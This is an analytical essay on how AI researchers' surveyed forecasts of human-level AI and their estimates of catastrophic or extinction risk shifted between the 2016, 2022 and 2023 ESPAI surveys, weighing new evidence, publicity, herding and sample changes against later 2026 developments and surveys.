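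By then, AI had done none of the four tasks with less than a 10% chance. Two of those were mathematical, and events in 2026 count against the forecasts for mathematics. One task, new in 2023, was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". In the 2023 forecast, this task reached a 50% chance later than HLMI did, so after 2047. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI in November 2026.

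Whether that proof satisfies the wording depends on how much people helped. A less famous result from the same month comes closer to meeting the requirement on human help. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) describes how a startup's research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. "Feasible" requires only that a leading lab could do the task within a year, so it is difficult to argue that this task is still decades off.

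The older mathematical task is more demanding. AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". In 2016 the median respondent gave this an even chance within 50 years (by 2066). Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, note that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026, which is substantial progress towards "routinely". But proving a conjecture that a person posed, even a famous one, doesn't meet the requirement to generate the theorems.

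Another task in the 2023 survey was to find and fix a security flaw in open-source software with more than 100,000 users, given one sentence of instructions and no further help. Researchers expected AI to be able to do this by 2033. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. This is very close to the survey task, though not every bug is a security flaw and the project involved more than a one-sentence request.

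These examples are not a random sample, and famous successes are easier to notice than tasks that AI still can't do. However, a broader check by Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that AI experts expected too little progress, though they did better than superforecasters. Todd scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress, but did not score the forecasts from these surveys.

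Most of the HLMI dates are too distant to check. The 2016 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. It had not arrived by the end of that year, which is consistent with the forecast. Some forecasters now expect much earlier dates than the 2023 respondents did. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The 2023 survey's forecast did not reach a 50% chance of automating that job until after 2047.

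## Do the shifts reflect evidence, salience or herding?

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and answers to the extinction questions hardly changed. There are four main ways to explain changes like these, and each predicts something different:

- New evidence gave researchers reasons to revise their estimates. Their answers should then have changed most where AI had done something new.
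- Publicity made some outcomes easier to imagine (salience). Estimates should then have risen for whatever was in the news.
- Researchers moved towards what others were saying (herding). Answers should then have bunched around well-known figures or the views of well-known people.
- A different mix of people answered. The changes between years should then be no larger than the differences between groups of respondents within one year could produce.

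### What happened between the two surveys

Several widely reported events fell between the two surveys:

- On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model.
- On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
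- On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many leading AI researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Grace and colleagues mention ChatGPT, both letters and governments' first steps towards regulation as background to the 2023 survey. One of those steps, a White House executive order, came six days after the survey closed, so it can't have influenced the answers.

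ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave researchers new evidence about what AI could do. The letters contained little new evidence, but they brought the risk of extinction to the attention of many people who had not thought about it.

### Publicity about extinction

The median estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes stayed the same in 2023, and the mean fell. Both should have risen if this publicity had driven the answers. The mean answer to the loss-of-control question also fell slightly, even though that question should have been especially sensitive to the pause letter, which warned about losing control of AI.

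This rules out a large effect of publicity, but not a small one. So few people answered the general extinction question in 2022 that the true mean could have risen by about four points without the change being distinguishable from chance. The median could also have stayed the same despite a modest rise in estimates, because people tend to give round numbers. Someone whose estimate rose from 4% to 7% might well write 5% both times. The mean and the share of respondents giving at least 10% are better guides because they also reflect changes among people whose estimates are far from the median.

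Publicity may have done little to make extinction more salient, because the survey's long-run impact question has named human extinction as an example since 2016. Even respondents who had never heard of the open letters had extinction in mind when they answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the framing of the questions. The wording may have raised the estimates in every round, but it can't explain a change from one round to the next.

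Salience might even help explain the fall in the mean. By October 2023, news about AI also covered deepfakes, job losses and many other harms short of extinction. On the long-run impact question, respondents who add probability to "on balance bad" have to take it from another outcome, which would explain why only answers to this question fell noticeably. Nobody appears to have tested this idea.

About half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks before they were asked about extinction, which could have had a similar effect by drawing some respondents' attention away from it. These risks included AI spreading false information, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern, and worsening economic inequality, which 71% rated the same way.

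It is unlikely to explain the whole fall, though. If the half who didn't rate the scenarios had still averaged 14%, the half who did would have had to average only 4% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check whether the two halves differ.

### Support for safety research rose before ChatGPT

The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose by 19 points between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, before ChatGPT and the open letters, and by another two points by 2023. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the first rise is still about four times its standard error. The second is smaller than its standard error.

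The small change after 2022 is hard to interpret, though, because researchers were saying how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". By late 2023 companies and governments were paying more attention to AI safety than a year earlier, so a researcher who wanted "more" in both years may have wanted a higher level of effort the second time.

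Support for safety research is also a poor measure of worry about extinction. AI Impacts defined safety research as research mainly aimed at minimising the potential risks of AI systems, a definition that covers everyday risks too. In 2023, it gave half of the respondents an extra example, about bias in AI, and this made no difference to the results.

The expected date of HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so a belief that human-level AI was much closer doesn't explain the earlier rise in concern. Arguments about AI risk may have spread within the field, or newcomers may have brought different views, but the surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

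### New evidence or excitement?

One would expect timelines to shorten after a year of rapid progress. Several tasks whose dates moved significantly earlier in 2023, such as writing bestselling fiction, involve language, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown striking progress. About a third of the task dates moved later, whereas general excitement about AI should have moved almost all of them earlier.

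The sizes of the shifts fit this explanation less well. The expected wait for HLMI, a general milestone, changed by about a third, but the expected wait for individual tasks changed on average by closer to a tenth.

New evidence could still be the reason. Researchers may have taken a single system that could write essays, translate and program as evidence that general AI was closer, even if they learned little from it about when a robot would fold laundry. But excitement about ChatGPT could have produced the same pattern, with big changes in a vague, distant forecast and small ones in forecasts about specific tasks.

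Researchers' reports of progress in their own areas changed only a little. Grace and colleagues asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of the time respondents had worked in their area. The share answering "second half" was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If researchers everywhere had seen progress speed up, the share might have risen more after ChatGPT. But this is a blunt measure, because for someone with ten years in an area, one remarkable year is only a fifth of the second half.

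Later events make it more likely that researchers were responding to real progress in 2023 and were not simply carried away. If they had been carried away, their forecasts should since have begun to look too early, but Todd's check of other expert forecasts found that experts had expected too little progress. The median date for general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus has also kept getting earlier, moving from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Researchers could still have changed their forecasts in the right direction for poor reasons.

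It is less clear what evidence could have lowered the mean risk estimate. Some researchers may have found it reassuring that ChatGPT usually did what people asked. In a 2023 poll of American voters cited by Grace and colleagues, those who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than those who had not. But the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, who had far more experience with AI, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

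In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters considered a global AI-related catastrophe about five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. If the surveyed researchers thought the same way, expecting human-level AI 13 years sooner should have raised their risk estimates.

The long-run impact question assumes that HLMI will exist and sets no deadline, so researchers could expect HLMI sooner without thinking it any more dangerous. Their answers to another set of questions suggest that many did, since their views on how quickly things would change after HLMI apparently stayed the same. These questions concern an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument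 for this about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI was 10% in all three surveys.

### Herding

Earlier survey results were well known by 2023. AI Impacts says the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. If researchers had moved towards the published date for HLMI, the 2023 forecast would have stayed near 2060.

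The risk estimates didn't move towards the best-known figure either. The most repeated result from 2022 was that about half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. In 2023, a smaller share of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability that high.

Herding should also make answers more alike, but the evidence on this is mixed. The highest answers to the long-run impact question came down a long way, as they would if people with extreme views had moved towards the majority. Answers to the general extinction question were as spread out as before. Grace and colleagues attribute the HLMI forecast's narrower confidence interval in 2023 to the larger sample, so it is not a sign of growing agreement.

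Researchers also do not seem to have deferred to public worry. In 2022, 59% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, after a year of publicity, the figure was still 55%.

Researchers may have paid more attention to eminent colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, and others may have shortened their timelines because he had. However, prominent researchers disagreed publicly about risk, so their colleagues had no single view to follow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes an online debate that had begun to turn tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Following others in such a debate could push people's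 answers apart, and the average might not move.

### A different mix of people

Changes in who answered can't explain much of the fall in timelines. The 2023 respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same date for HLMI as the full sample. Respondents' years in the field and citation counts made no significant difference.

Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. But a gap of that size would not produce the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had.

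The fall in the mean risk estimate is harder to explain, because in the worst case the higher drop-out in 2022 could account for most of it. However, the extinction questions come at the end of the survey, so people who left early did not answer those either. If their absence had raised the mean risk estimate in 2022, it should also have raised the mean answer to the general extinction question, and both should have fallen in 2023, when almost everyone finished. Instead, the mean extinction answer rose slightly, although the 2022 sample was small enough that chance could have hidden a fall of up to about three points. Drop-out may therefore explain part of the change, but probably not most of it.

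A change in who responded is a more plausible explanation for the rise in concern between 2016 and 2022. The number of authors at the two conferences had grown roughly fivefold, so many of the 2022 respondents can't have been in the field in 2016. These newcomers may have been more worried than the researchers who were already there.

### Following the same people over time

Each survey drew a largely fresh sample, and none asked respondents what had changed their minds. A fall in the average could therefore mean that most people lowered their estimates a little, that a few lowered them a lot, or that different people answered. AI Impacts gave some returning respondents the same questions in 2022, but it does not appear to have published how their individual answers changed.

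A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, would help. The Forecasting Research Institute set one up in 2025, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It can show whether its members revise their forecasts after a new model comes out, and their written reasons can help distinguish evidence from excitement. But it started about two years too late to show why researchers' answers changed between 2022 and 2023.

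The institute's published forecasts also show why its results can't simply extend the earlier series. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes. These probabilities are much higher than those researchers give for extinction, but the events are much less severe.

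Other studies let participants reconsider their answers within a few months. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes one in which 272 specialists from 37 countries ranked AI risks by priority. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Researchers can see these revisions, but the method also encourages herding. Someone who moves towards the group may have learned from it or may only want to fit in.

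Interviews can reveal the reasons behind researchers' estimates. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Field et al. attribute many researchers' expectation of enormous change to the idea that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. The interviews took place two years after the 2023 survey, so they can't show whether this idea contributed to the earlier shift.

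### Surveys since 2023

The best source for a longer trend would be the fourth ESPAI survey, which Grace ran in 2024. AI Impacts described its results as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025, but they do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. They could show whether the lower 2023 mean lasted and whether timelines continued to shorten.

In a larger survey, a team from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the centre concludes from the answers that existential risk is not what concerns these researchers.

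This is consistent with a median of 5%, because an open question measures what comes to mind first, which is close to measuring salience directly. A researcher could worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, and still give extinction a 5% chance when asked about it. Grace also criticises the survey's methods. Its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 ESPAI survey, and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

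In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median risk of 25% by 2100. This is five times the ESPAI median, but it doesn't show that researchers' estimates have risen, because most people who publish at machine-learning conferences don't work on AI safety. People whose careers are devoted to reducing a risk are likely to think it is larger than their colleagues do.

A survey reported in November 2026 suggests wider unease. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The closest ESPAI question, in 2023, was which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 39% a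 faster one.

These two results do not establish a trend, because the 2023 question covered all AI progress and did not offer the option of stopping, and a preference for slower development is not an estimate of the risk. Publicity may also have affected the answers by then. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, which accused leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views. Millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. If researchers now gave higher answers to the ESPAI questions, it would be harder than in 2023 to tell whether salience or evidence was the cause, because the publicity has coincided with rapid progress in AI.
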